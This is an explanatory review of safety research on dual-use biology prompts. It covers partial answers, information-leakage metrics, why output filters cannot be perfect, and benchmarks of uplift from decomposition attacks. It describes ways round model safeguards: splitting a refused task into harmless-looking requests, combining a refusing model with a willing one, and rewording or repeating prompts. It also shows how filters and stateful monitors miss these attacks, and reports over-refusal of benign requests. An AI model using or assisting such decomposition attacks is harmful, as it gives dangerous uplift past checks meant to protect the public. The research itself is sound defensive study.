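The team ran a separate test on 620 biology prompts. Many asked for information that could help someone cause serious harm if the model gave it in full, and others only sounded dangerous. In the controlled comparison, the models were equally safe, but the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3. Of its unsafe answers, 14.7% had a moderate or high harm rating, compared with 42.7% for o3.

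Those percentages exclude the safe answers, so GPT-5 gave a seriously harmful answer to less than 14.7% of the prompts. The two models are also too different for safe-completion training to explain the whole difference in severity. Still, the severity ratings are the study's best evidence that general answers leave less residual harm, although they are a grader's estimates and nobody tested what a person could do with the answers.

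### Partial answers since GPT-5

OpenAI's safety report on a later model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), still uses "safe completion rate" as its main measure on difficult safety prompts. Astra scored 0.970 for safety on dual-use biology prompts, up from 0.911 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored slightly lower than Sol for not refusing benign biology prompts, at 0.978 compared with 0.989.

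The safe completion rate is the share of answers that OpenAI's policies don't disallow. Those policies allow general help on many restricted subjects, so a high rate doesn't show that this help is harmless. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biology safeguards, noted in its earlier testing of GPT-5.6 Sol that answers other than refusals can differ substantially in risk.

Models from other developers also give partial answers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading models on protein-design requests. Each task came in three versions, which differed only in whether the protein posed a low, intermediate or high biological risk. Nine of the models refused fewer than half of the riskiest requests and gave partial answers to at least 10% of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partly answered 64.3%.

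A test that records only whether a model refused would miss this behaviour, but counting partial answers does not show how risky they are. In *RefusalBench*, they range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a harmless change of subject, and the study did not measure uplift. Many of the partial answers were not signs of caution. When the nine models partially answered the riskiest requests, automated judges attributed only 32.4% of those answers to safety concerns. Across all the models tested, partial answers and indirect refusals together were more common for benign requests (18.0%) than for the riskiest (13.5%).

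A model may also decline a request and then give detailed guidance in the same response, as *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out. The words "I can't help with that" are therefore no better a measure of residual harm than a log entry marking an answer as redacted.

The main argument for partial answers is that refusals also block harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every one of the riskiest requests in *RefusalBench*, but it also refused 76.6% of the benign ones. A researcher working on an ordinary human protein would usually have got no help from it, and even a general answer would have been better.

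### A test with matched requests

*OpenSafeIntent*, published in July 2026, examines whether such general answers are safe. The benchmark has 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Within each set, the subject and level of detail stay as constant as possible, so a change in a model's behaviour should reflect the apparent intent of the request.

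The researchers tested 20 models and sorted their answers to the dual-use prompts into refusals, high-level answers, reframed answers and direct answers. Suppose a child in the treasure hunt asks an adult where the prize is. "Under the old apple tree" is a direct answer, and "somewhere outdoors" is a high-level one. A reframed answer offers concrete help with a safer task, such as writing clues for another hunt.

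Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the answers. Refusals were too rare for the researchers to report a rate.

| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level, on the original subject | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Concrete, after reframing the task | 54.18% | 18.65% |
| Direct | 21.60% | 52.06% |

The high-level answers contained no operational detail, yet the grader judged more than half of them unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* explains that an abstract answer can still reveal a useful mechanism, weak point or strategy. If the treasure hunt has 16 possible hiding places and only four are outdoors, the hint "somewhere outdoors" rules out three-quarters of them, even though it gives the child no instructions.

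Evaluators have to decide how to count that kind of help. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models answer information-seeking questions, scores conceptual answers as safe, but it also scores an answer as unsafe if it leaves a malicious person measurably closer to their goal, even if the answer is incomplete. "Somewhere outdoors" arguably meets both descriptions. A policy that permits all high-level information would allow it, but a grader looking for any useful help would mark it unsafe. This difference may be one reason OpenAI's results look so much better than those of *OpenSafeIntent*.

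The differences between types of task fit the same explanation. Models were most consistently safe across the three versions of a task when the task asked for a plan or procedure, and considerably less so when it asked for an explanation or help with troubleshooting. Instructions are easy to recognise as risky, but a reader can also learn how to make something work from an explanation of why it fails.

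Small changes in wording often affected whether an answer was safe, too. For each dual-use request, the researchers compared a model's answers to the five phrasings. On average, all five answers were safe in 53.24% of cases, all five were unsafe in 21.39%, and the rest were mixed. Someone who tried every phrasing would therefore have received at least one unsafe answer in nearly 47% of cases.

Some of that variation may be due to chance rather than wording. Most of the models ran at their default settings, which usually include some randomness, so the same prompt could have produced a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. To show that the wording was responsible, the researchers would also have needed to repeat each prompt unchanged. A malicious user could exploit either source of variation, by rewording a prompt or by repeating it.

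GPT-5.4, which had safe-completion training, had the highest average helpfulness of the 20 models when unsafe answers counted as zero. But it still gave unsafe answers to some dual-use prompts. When the researchers showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate, GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal. Teaching it the rule more clearly might not fix those cases, because it could already apply the rule when asked.

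### Does removing detail remove the risk?

*OpenSafeIntent* concludes that removing procedural detail does not necessarily remove risk. The figures support this, because high-level answers could be reliably safe only if the grader were wrong about nearly all the ones it marked unsafe. But the figures do not show that high-level answers are as dangerous as direct ones, even though the figure for high-level answers (58.14%) is higher than the figure for direct answers (52.06%).

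One reason the comparison cannot show how making an answer more general affects its safety is that each model chose how to answer. It may have answered directly when a request looked innocent and in general terms when it looked dangerous. The high-level answers would then have come from the more hazardous requests, and might have been even less safe with the detail left in.

The low figure for reframed answers has a similar weakness, because some requests may be easy to turn into a safer task and others impossible. An answer also counts as reframed only if it has moved to a safer task, so part of the low figure follows from the definition.

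These percentages also count every unsafe answer equally, whether it hints at a weak point in general terms or gives complete instructions. Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion training made unsafe answers less harmful, which could be true even if high-level answers are unsafe as often as direct ones.

The only grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 20 models tested. To check its judgments, four computer science undergraduates rated Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 120 prompts. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, the grader differed from the students' average by 0.38 points overall. A single student differed from the other three by 0.36, which suggests that the grader was about as reliable as a person.

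Agreement was much worse on the dual-use prompts, where the grader's error was 0.78 and a single student's was 0.56. The grader's harm scores were on average 0.71 points lower than the students'. If the students were right, the grader was too lenient, and more than 58.14% of the high-level answers may have been unsafe. The high figure is therefore unlikely to be the result of an oversensitive grader, unless the students were even more oversensitive. This is possible because they were not specialists in the hazardous subjects and might have overrated answers that merely sounded alarming.

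A lenient grader could still have distorted the comparison between kinds of answer. Reframed answers tend to sound responsible, and if the grader was more lenient with them than with other answers, their real advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers did not report the human check separately for each kind of answer, so the check does not show whether this happened.

A better test would have one model answer the same requests in each style, then measure what people could do with the answers. OpenAI's controlled comparison comes closer to this than *OpenSafeIntent* does, because its two models received the same prompts and differed only in safety training. Safe-completion training made the answers to dual-use prompts safer. But it teaches a model both to offer alternatives and to speak in general terms, and Yuan and colleagues did not report separate results for each.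 The improvement could have come mostly from the alternatives, which *OpenSafeIntent* would probably class as reframing.

On this evidence, a developer should prefer answering a safer question to answering the original one vaguely, if the safer answer is enough for the user. A locksmith who asks why a certain lock fails may be happy with advice on choosing a better one, but a locksmith who has to repair that lock needs the explanation. OpenAI partly accommodates such users in biology through a programme that gives vetted organisations access to riskier answers.

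For everyone else, OpenAI worries less about a single biology answer that gets past a safeguard than about persistent questioning. It expects that someone trying to cause severe harm would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. A general overview alone is of limited use to such a person, but it can help them work out what to ask next.

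## Measuring what harmless-looking answers reveal together

To judge the risk from follow-up questions, a developer has to measure what the replies reveal together. In 2023, David Glukhov and several colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, gave a theoretical argument that filters on a model's output cannot be complete. A year later they proposed a way to measure what gets through.

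### Why a perfect output filter is impossible

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) define a filter as a rule that passes permitted text unchanged and replaces everything else with something harmless, such as a refusal. They argue that such a rule cannot be reliable if it depends on what the text means.

For computer programs, the argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. It implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will behave in a forbidden way. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, though detecting malware is difficult in practice too.

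A second argument covers ordinary text. A coded message is as informative as the original to anyone who can decode it, so a filter that forbids the original should also forbid the coded version. If a model can write in any code, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can read, then any innocent sentence could encode a forbidden one, so the filter has to permit everything or nothing. This proof applies only to filters that check the output alone, and it assumes that the model follows coding instructions perfectly, which the models of 2023 did not do.

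The third argument is that users can mount decomposition attacks, even against a filter that judges each text on its own correctly. The paper calls these attacks mosaic prompts, which recalls the mosaic theory of secrecy law. Isaac Asimov had used the same idea in fiction in which several robots each perform an apparently innocent action and together poison someone.

*LLM Censorship* also explains that the third argument may matter less in practice because the user usually has to know how the separate answers fit together. Any chatbot will supply the letters of the alphabet, but only someone who already knows a secret text can spell it out with them. So how much the pieces help depends on the user, and the team said researchers would have to assess the risk case by case. A revised version, *Position* (2024), appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

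Later work supports the conclusion that filters cannot catch everything. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proved that for some language models no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) tested real models and found that more filtering reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero. Both papers count harmful outputs, so neither measures whether a user learned something dangerous from harmless ones.

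### Wanting the words or wanting the fact

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, which Glukhov and colleagues first released in July 2024, separates two kinds of adversary. One is the *security adversary*, who wants the model to produce a forbidden output. People who use jailbreaks are the usual example. This adversary either succeeds or fails, and anyone with a definition of forbidden output can tell which by reading the answer.

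An *inferential adversary* wants to learn a forbidden fact, whether or not the model ever states it. In the treasure hunt, a security adversary is a child trying to make an adult say "under the old apple tree". The child fails if no adult says those words. An inferential adversary may instead hear from one adult that the prize is outdoors and from another that it is somewhere shady, and then work out the rest. If you checked each adult's words for the forbidden phrase, you would find nothing wrong.

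A security test can also count a jailbreak as a success when the user gains no harmful information because the answer is wrong or the user already knew it.

### A measure of leakage

To measure what an inferential adversary gains, Glukhov and colleagues compare the probability the adversary gives to the correct answer before questioning the model with the probability afterwards. They call the result impermissible information leakage:

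leakage = p_after × log(p_after ÷ p_before)

The logarithm measures how many times larger the belief has become. Counting correct answers is simpler, but it misses an adversary who goes from a hunch to near-certainty without changing their answer. The table gives invented cases, using natural logarithms.

| Belief before | Belief after | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
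| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 4.50 | 4.05 |

The first two rows show why the team multiplies by the final belief. In both, the belief has grown ninefold, so the logarithm is the same. But the first adversary is now fairly sure of the right answer, while the second still thinks that answer is almost certainly wrong and is unlikely to act on it. The weighting makes the first leak count a hundred times as much.

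In the last two rows, the score works less well as a measure of danger. Both adversaries end up 90% sure of the same fact and could do the same things with it, but one leak scores nearly eight times the other because that adversary started out confidently wrong. The score is a reasonable measure of how much someone learned, but a developer worried about what people might do would also want to know how confident they ended up. An average score can hide this, since a few corrected mistakes can outweigh many smaller gains.

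### What the experiments found

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions meant to stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. For the 2024 version of the paper, they kept only questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe, 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. A small attacking model tried to answer them with help from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, with filters on its input and output. The attacking model could send up to six requests per question, and the team ran each attack five times. They skipped questions on which the attacking model was already confident.

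One method was a decomposition attack, and the other was PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model keeps revising a prompt to get a forbidden answer from another model.

| Subject | Attacking model | Leakage, decomposition attack | Leakage, jailbreak | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Biology | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
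| Chemistry | Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

The decomposition attack leaked more in all four comparisons, but the chemistry result with Mistral was not statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference that large about 32% of the time. A strict correction for making four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. Only the two Llama results meet that standard, so the biology result with Mistral would not be significant either, although it has the highest leakage in the table.

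The leakage scores are hard to interpret, partly because the paper writes "log" without giving a base. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.95 means that someone guessing among four options goes from a 25% chance of being right to about 81%. With base 2, the chance rises to about 67%. Either is a substantial gain from six answers that had to pass a filter.

The filters also flagged the decomposition attack less often, averaging 0.03 to 0.34 flagged interactions per attack, compared with 0.13 to 2.07 for the jailbreak. A provider that suspends accounts after several flags would therefore have caught fewer decomposition attacks than jailbreaks.

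The team suspects that PAIR did worse because it has to avoid the filters while getting a clear answer to a question they forbid, and these aims conflict. The decomposition attack could learn a little from every reply. That explanation is plausible, but the test may also have handicapped PAIR by allowing it only six queries. PAIR's original paper is titled *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The result shows that combining harmless answers can beat one simple jailbreak under a tight query limit, but not that it beats jailbreaks in general.

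### The larger version

Glukhov and colleagues redid the experiments for the version presented in 2025 at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. They used 126 questions on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on computer security, with three attacking models and four target models. In their charts, the decomposition attack again leaked more than PAIR on average.

The team had trained one of the targets, a copy of Llama, to forget hazardous material in biology and computer security. Its score on the whole WMDP test fell from 66.0% to 37.5%, where guessing would give about 25%, but the decomposition attack worked about as well against it as before. This suggests that a model that has forgotten the answers to dangerous questions still has plenty of general knowledge that helps someone else answer them.

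A small model may also do better on a hard question simply because it has written out the relevant considerations, regardless of which model answers its requests. Neither version of the paper reports a control in which the attacking model answered its own requests, so some of the measured leakage may be the attacking model's own reasoning. If so, a target that had lost much of its knowledge of the subject would appear to leak almost as much as one that had kept it.

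The attack also failed often. The small models often wrote requests that the target could not answer, especially for the computer security questions. Some facts, especially in chemistry, do not follow from anything more general and can only be looked up. The team expects stronger open models to be better at this kind of attack, and the open models available in 2026 are far more capable than those in the study.

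### A limit on leakage, and what it costs

A provider that can measure leakage can try to cap it. Glukhov and colleagues define a safeguard that keeps the expected leakage about a forbidden fact, averaged over the answers the system might give, below a chosen limit, ε. The limit must hold even for the worst choice of questions and the worst starting beliefs in a specified range.

A limit on each answer does not limit the total, because an adversary can keep asking. The team proved that k answers can leak at most

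k × ε + (a term for how the answers depend on one another)

The extra term disappears if the answers are independent of one another once the forbidden fact is fixed. In that case, with a limit of 0.05 per answer, six answers can leak at most 6 × 0.05 = 0.30. For someone choosing among four options, a leak of 0.05 corresponds to a rise from 25% to about 30%, and a leak of 0.30 to a rise to about 47%. After 28 answers the cap is 1.40, which is more than the leak that would make that person completely certain (about 1.39), so it no longer limits what that person could learn.

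The independence condition is stricter than it may sound, and the two pay averages don't meet it. Each could pass a strict limit alone, but together they give the leaver's exact pay, 68,000. For a reader who had thought that figure had one chance in a hundred, the leakage would be about 4.6. The simple sum fails here because both averages depend on what the other four people earn, so they are linked even after the leaver's salary is fixed. The extra term accounts for this link, but a provider would have to calculate it for every combination of questions. A limit that uses only the simple sum is therefore least reliable when answers reveal a fact only in combination, which is the case that worries people most.

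To enforce the limit, the team adapts a technique that survey researchers use to protect people who answer sensitive questions. The system sends the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise sends an empty reply:

t = ε ÷ (the most that one full answer could leak)

with t never above 1. If a full answer could leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, t is 0.1, and the user gets a real answer one time in ten. To keep the total for six answers below 0.05, the provider would have to send only one real answer in sixty.

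This shows how weak a limit on the average can be. With t at 0.1, the system sends, on average, nine blanks for every answer that leaks the full 0.5, so someone who makes six requests has a 47% chance of receiving at least one full answer. Delaying a patient adversary may have some value, but the answer that eventually arrives is as dangerous as it would have been without the safeguard.

The proof also assumes that an empty reply reveals nothing. That is reasonable if the system withholds answers at the same rate for every question. If it withheld answers only to questions close to a forbidden subject, an empty reply would reveal that the question was close to one. But a uniform rate means the system also withholds nine in ten answers to harmless questions, such as those about spelling.

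If an empty reply is worthless to honest users, a system that answers a tenth of the time gives them a tenth of the value, which is exactly the loss the formula gives. The published version of the paper moves this mechanism to an appendix, and a provider would be unlikely to adopt it in this form.

Glukhov and colleagues also derive a trade-off for any safeguard that meets the limit. An honest user can learn a lot only if they want to know something other than the forbidden fact, or if the answers would make an adversary more confident of something harmless. If a locksmith and a burglar both want to know why a certain lock fails, the limit restricts what either can learn. If the locksmith wants to know which replacement to buy, the locksmith may be able to learn much more. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a badly designed safeguard could let honest users learn far less than the theorem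 allows.

An evaluation should therefore measure how much useful information a system withholds as well as how much sensitive information it leaks. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), a study of groups of AI agents that each hold part of some private information, does this by pairing each sensitive request with a benign one. One score averages the share of sensitive requests blocked and the share of benign requests answered, so a system that refused everything would get 50%. The same system would get zero on a stricter score, which counts a pair only if the system blocks the sensitive request and answers the benign one.

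The theory can also be used to estimate how many queries an adversary needs. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) finds that the minimum number is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks, so halving the leak doubles the minimum. Experiments on seven language models followed this pattern closely. Showing users the model's reasoning, or the probabilities it gave to each word, leaked about half a bit more per query and cut the typical number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. The experiments covered jailbreaks and two other attacks but not the combination of harmless answers, so the numbers may not apply there. They suggest that a provider can slow some adversaries by hiding the reasoning and probabilities, which deprives users of less than withholding the answer would.

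### What a provider would have to know

To set any such limit, a provider has to know what its adversaries already believe. This was easy in the experiments because the adversary was a language model, and the researchers could read the probability it gave to each option. Nobody can do that for a person. The theory deals with this by covering a range of possible starting beliefs, but somebody has to choose the range. If it includes an expert who lacks only one piece, almost any answer on the subject might supply that piece, so the provider would have to withhold nearly everything. The provider could exclude that expert from the range, but then the guarantee would not cover them. Courts had the same difficulty with the CIA's hypothetical observer, and a formula does not supply the missing evidence of what an adversary already knows.

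The assumption is easier to defend when the secret is in a document given to the model. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies how an adversary can infer such secrets from benign outputs. Its formal test specifies a probability distribution over the possible documents, and its adversary sees only the text an ordinary user would see. Researchers can specify those conditions because they set up the secret themselves. Nobody knows the equivalent distribution for scientific knowledge scattered across libraries and websites.

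The limit applies to one forbidden question at a time, so the provider also needs a list of these questions and the forbidden answers to each. A statistics office can list its confidential figures, but an AI developer can only name broad subjects such as biological weapons. A list of every dangerous fact would be enormous, go out of date quickly and be dangerous to keep. The limit would not protect any fact missing from the list.

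The experiments treat the right answer to each WMDP question as forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that experts did not consider the questions and answers explicitly dangerous, and that they chose the items because automatic filters flagged them. The results therefore show that an adversary can learn information the filters are meant to block, but they don't show that this information is dangerous, since the filters may have flagged harmless material.

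Models can also answer some multiple-choice questions without the relevant knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models could answer many of the WMDP biology questions from patterns in the options, and kept 868 questions after removing those. *BenchMarker* (2026) points out that a model that succeeds from the options alone may have inferred the question from them rather than used a superficial shortcut. The before-and-after comparison partly corrects for this problem, because a shortcut available at the start would already have raised the first probability.

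It does not remove the help that the options give afterwards. Suppose a few harmless answers rule out two of the four options and give no information about the other two. Belief in the right one rises from 25% to 50%. That is a leakage of 0.35 in natural logarithms, more than the jailbreak produced with Llama in either subject. But a person planning something harmful does not start with four options, one of which is guaranteed to be right, and ruling out two wrong ideas among thousands would help very little.

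Knowing a fact is also different from being able to use it. *SciHazard* (2026), a safety benchmark, criticises WMDP for testing only whether a model can recall hazardous knowledge. The uplift tests that followed come closer to measuring what developers fear, because they test whether someone can complete a task.

### From removing names to differential privacy

Glukhov and colleagues argue that filtering a chatbot's answers one by one repeats a mistake that organisations once made when publishing data about people. They removed the names and assumed that this was enough. Researchers then showed that a combination of ordinary details could single out one person, especially when a reader had information from elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues hope that AI safety will change as privacy research did.

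Privacy researchers responded with *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006. It requires any published result to be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included. Statisticians usually achieve this by adding a controlled amount of random noise.

Dwork chose this definition because a stronger one had failed. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) describes Dwork and Moni Naor's proof that no useful data release can prevent every disclosure when there is no limit on what outside information readers may have. In their example, someone knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average for some group. Publishing that average then reveals her height to that person, even if she is not in the data. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes the passage in which Dwork therefore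 moved "from absolute guarantees about disclosures to relative ones".

The relative guarantee is designed to let people learn general facts. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of Rick, a smoker who takes part in a 1950s study that finds smoking causes lung cancer. Rick's insurer may then charge him more. This does not violate differential privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him.

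The comparison with AI safety fails here because the leakage limit restricts how far a reader's beliefs may move, a kind of guarantee that differential privacy gave up. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains that a statistics agency that limited changes in readers' beliefs would also have to suppress the finding that smoking causes cancer. Suppressing such findings would defeat the purpose of a census, but an AI developer may want to do so for a few subjects, where the dangerous knowledge is itself a general fact about how something works. Statisticians avoided the problem by protecting individual records such as Rick's and publishing everything else. An AI developer has no equivalent record to protect, so it cannot do the same.

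Some privacy researchers think the stronger guarantee was dismissed too quickly. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) objects that anyone who knows how far Gross's height is from an average already has sensitive information, so the published average is not solely responsible for the disclosure. It argues that limiting what readers can infer is sometimes compatible with useful data, for instance when honest users and the adversary want different things. The trade-off for chatbots depends on nearly the same condition, under which a locksmith who needs a replacement fares better than one who needs to know why the old lock failed.

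Developers could still borrow Dwork's relative guarantee. Differential privacy compares results with and without a person's data. The leakage score instead compares an adversary's beliefs before and after the conversation, so it would be just as high if the adversary could have found the same information with a search engine in a minute. A closer equivalent for a chatbot would be a test of uplift, which compares what an adversary can do with the chatbot and without it.

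## Testing how much separate answers help with refused tasks

A language model can refuse a task and still supply most of what someone needs to finish it with another model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this by pairing a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker, more willing one. In one test, the models had to write code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and the open model Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, while neither succeeded in more than about 3% alone. Llama alone did no better when it worked through the task in parts, so splitting the task could not explain the improvement.

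The size of the gain depended on the weak model. Mistral 7B scored 24% alone and 50% with help from Claude. The tasks were synthetic, and GPT-4 judged the code because hiring experts would have cost too much.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They found that later models such as GPT-4o do not refuse the example tasks in that study, so users of those models have no need to split the tasks up. The WMDP questions that Glukhov and colleagues used have the same weakness, since Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing. Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder set, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). An earlier version of their paper was titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.

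### Questions that can show uplift

BSD defines uplift as the difference between two success rates on the same set of tasks, T:

uplift(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

The first rate is the share of tasks an attacker completes with a strong model's help, and the second is the share that a weak, non-refusing model completes alone. The formula counts right answers and, unlike the leakage score, does not account for the attacker's confidence.

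Suppose a beginner working alone correctly answers 15 of 50 hard baking questions, and 24 after talking to a professional baker. The rates are 30% and 48%, so the uplift is 18 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues would divide the second rate by the first and get 1.6. If the beginner had started at 2% and reached 20%, the difference would still be 18 points but the ratio would be 10. A report of uplift should therefore give both rates.

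A question is useful for this test only if the weak model cannot answer it, a safety-trained model refuses it, and a strong model without safety training could answer it. If the weak model can already answer the question, help from another model adds little. If the safety-trained model doesn't refuse, the attacker can ask it directly, and if no model can answer, the attacker can't get help from one.

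To find such questions, the team had GPT-4.1 write more difficult and more hazardous variations on the WMDP biology questions. The paper reports these numbers:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 4,800 |
| Three willing strong models agreed on the answer | 4,042 |
| Safety-trained Claude models refused | 1,227 |
| Weak models usually answered wrongly | 50 |

An appendix describes three batches of candidates totaling 7,500, so either about 1% or about 0.7% of the candidates survived. The team also produced 15 cybersecurity questions, which it shares only with researchers who apply for them, much as IBBIS does with the restricted protein data.

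There is some evidence that the biology questions test knowledge of biology. Across ten models, the ranking on BSD had a correlation of 0.94 with a ranking based on several other biology tests, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the original WMDP biology questions, the correlation was only 0.11.

### How much GPT-5 helped

A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, was the attacker. To answer each biology question, it could send up to 12 requests to the strong model, GPT-5. When the researchers asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it got 1.3% right because it refused nearly all of them. With separate requests, the attacker got 45.3% right using an existing version of the attack and 50.6% using the researchers' improved version.

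The rise from 1.3% makes GPT-5's help look greater than it was. The test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so GPT-5 scored far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The fair comparison is with Qwen alone, whose score Brown and colleagues describe only as close to random guessing. They give figures for a stricter control, in which Qwen also answered its own separate requests and got between 27.6% and 33.2% right. On those figures, GPT-5's answers added between 12 and 23 percentage points, which is still a substantial gain from a model that refuses almost all of these questions.

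The results for other strong models varied widely. Each range for separate requests covers both versions of the attack.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3–50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6–46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8–65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0–68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4–74.0% |
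| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3–82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2–82.0% |

Brown and colleagues conclude that separate requests often beat the best jailbreaks. The improved version was well ahead on GPT-5 and o3 and slightly ahead on GPT-4o. On the other four models, at least one jailbreak did as well or better, even though the limit of 12 requests may have weakened the jailbreaks. The advantage on GPT-5 suggests that better protection against jailbreaks leaves separate requests as the easier method.

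But the strong models often refused the separate requests too. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. More than half of the requests were therefore suspicious enough on their own for each model to refuse them. A provider that counted refusals by account would have seen many of them.

As in Glukhov and colleagues' experiments, some of the gain might have come from working through each question in writing. The team checked this on the original WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 did not refuse. Splitting these into separate requests produced fewer right answers than asking GPT-4.1 directly. Splitting loses information, because the strong model is never given the whole problem and the weak one has to put the answers together. The gain on BSD must therefore come mainly from help that the strong model would otherwise have refused to give.

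The same result suggests that refusals still have some value. Three strong models had agreed on the answer to every BSD question, so a fully willing GPT-5 could probably have answered most of them. The attacker got only about half of the answers through separate requests. Nobody tested a willing GPT-5, so the amount of help its refusals prevented is a guess.

### When the attacker has a better model

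GPT-5 added less when the attacker had a stronger open model than the small Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-72B got 68% right alone and 78% with GPT-5, and Qwen3-235B got 73% either way. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71%, but its low starting score was partly due to its own refusals, which a determined attacker could remove with further training.

These results suggest that a person with a good open model gained little from GPT-5, which could reassure GPT-5's developer. But that person could already answer most of the questions. That is still a concern, and a measure of marginal risk would not capture it.

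The zero for Qwen3 may also be partly due to how the team chose the questions. A Qwen3 model was one of the three whose agreement decided the right answers, which gave Qwen3-235B an advantage when it worked alone. Gemini 2.5 raised its score by 12 points, so the questions were still hard enough to show some uplift.

### How far to trust the questions

Fifty questions is a small sample, and the paper's error margins of two or three points seem to reflect only repeated runs on the same questions, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If these 50 were a random sample of hazardous biology questions, a score of 45.3% would have a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. The uplift was smaller on the 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them.

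The answer key is a more serious problem. The team treated an answer as correct if DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose it, and GPT-4.1 had also written the questions. Models that learned from similar text can share a mistake. The last selection step may have made this worse, because it kept questions on which the weak models disagreed with the strong ones. The weak models would usually have been wrong, but whenever the three strong models shared an error and a weak model had the right answer, the question would have been counted as hard. Some of the apparent uplift could then come from weak models learning to repeat the strong models' mistakes.

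The team selected the questions partly because Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused them, then tested both models on those questions. Their low scores when asked directly are largely a result of that selection, so they are weak evidence of how cautious the models are. GPT-5's refusals are better evidence because it wasn't used to select the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini answered most of the questions directly, so only some of the strong models met BSD's requirement that they refuse.

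No one tested whether a person could do something dangerous with the answers, either. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can be an imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. That is reasonable for running hundreds of cheap trials, but trials with people, such as the eight-week laboratory study, are much better evidence of real ability.

### Recognising the requests

The team also tested whether a filter could distinguish harmful separate requests from harmless ones, and reported the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

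| Llama Guard 3 8B, a standard filter | Separate requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.89 |

As supplied, the filter ranked separate requests only slightly better than chance. Training it on a fifth of the experiment's requests helped, but a provider would rarely have such a good sample of a new attacker's style. A trained filter would therefore probably do worse in practice than the second row shows.

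In another respect, the test was hard for the filter. The requests labelled harmless came from WMDP questions, which are also about hazardous biology and computer security. They are much harder to tell apart from requests derived from BSD than questions about spelling or holiday plans would be. A provider with many biologists among its users would face a similar difficulty, because a stricter filter would block their ordinary questions.

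The researchers also tried stateful monitoring, in which the monitors judged each user by the most suspicious requests in that user's history. This raised the trained Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. The AUC for Llama 3 70B, a larger model that can reason better about several requests together, rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

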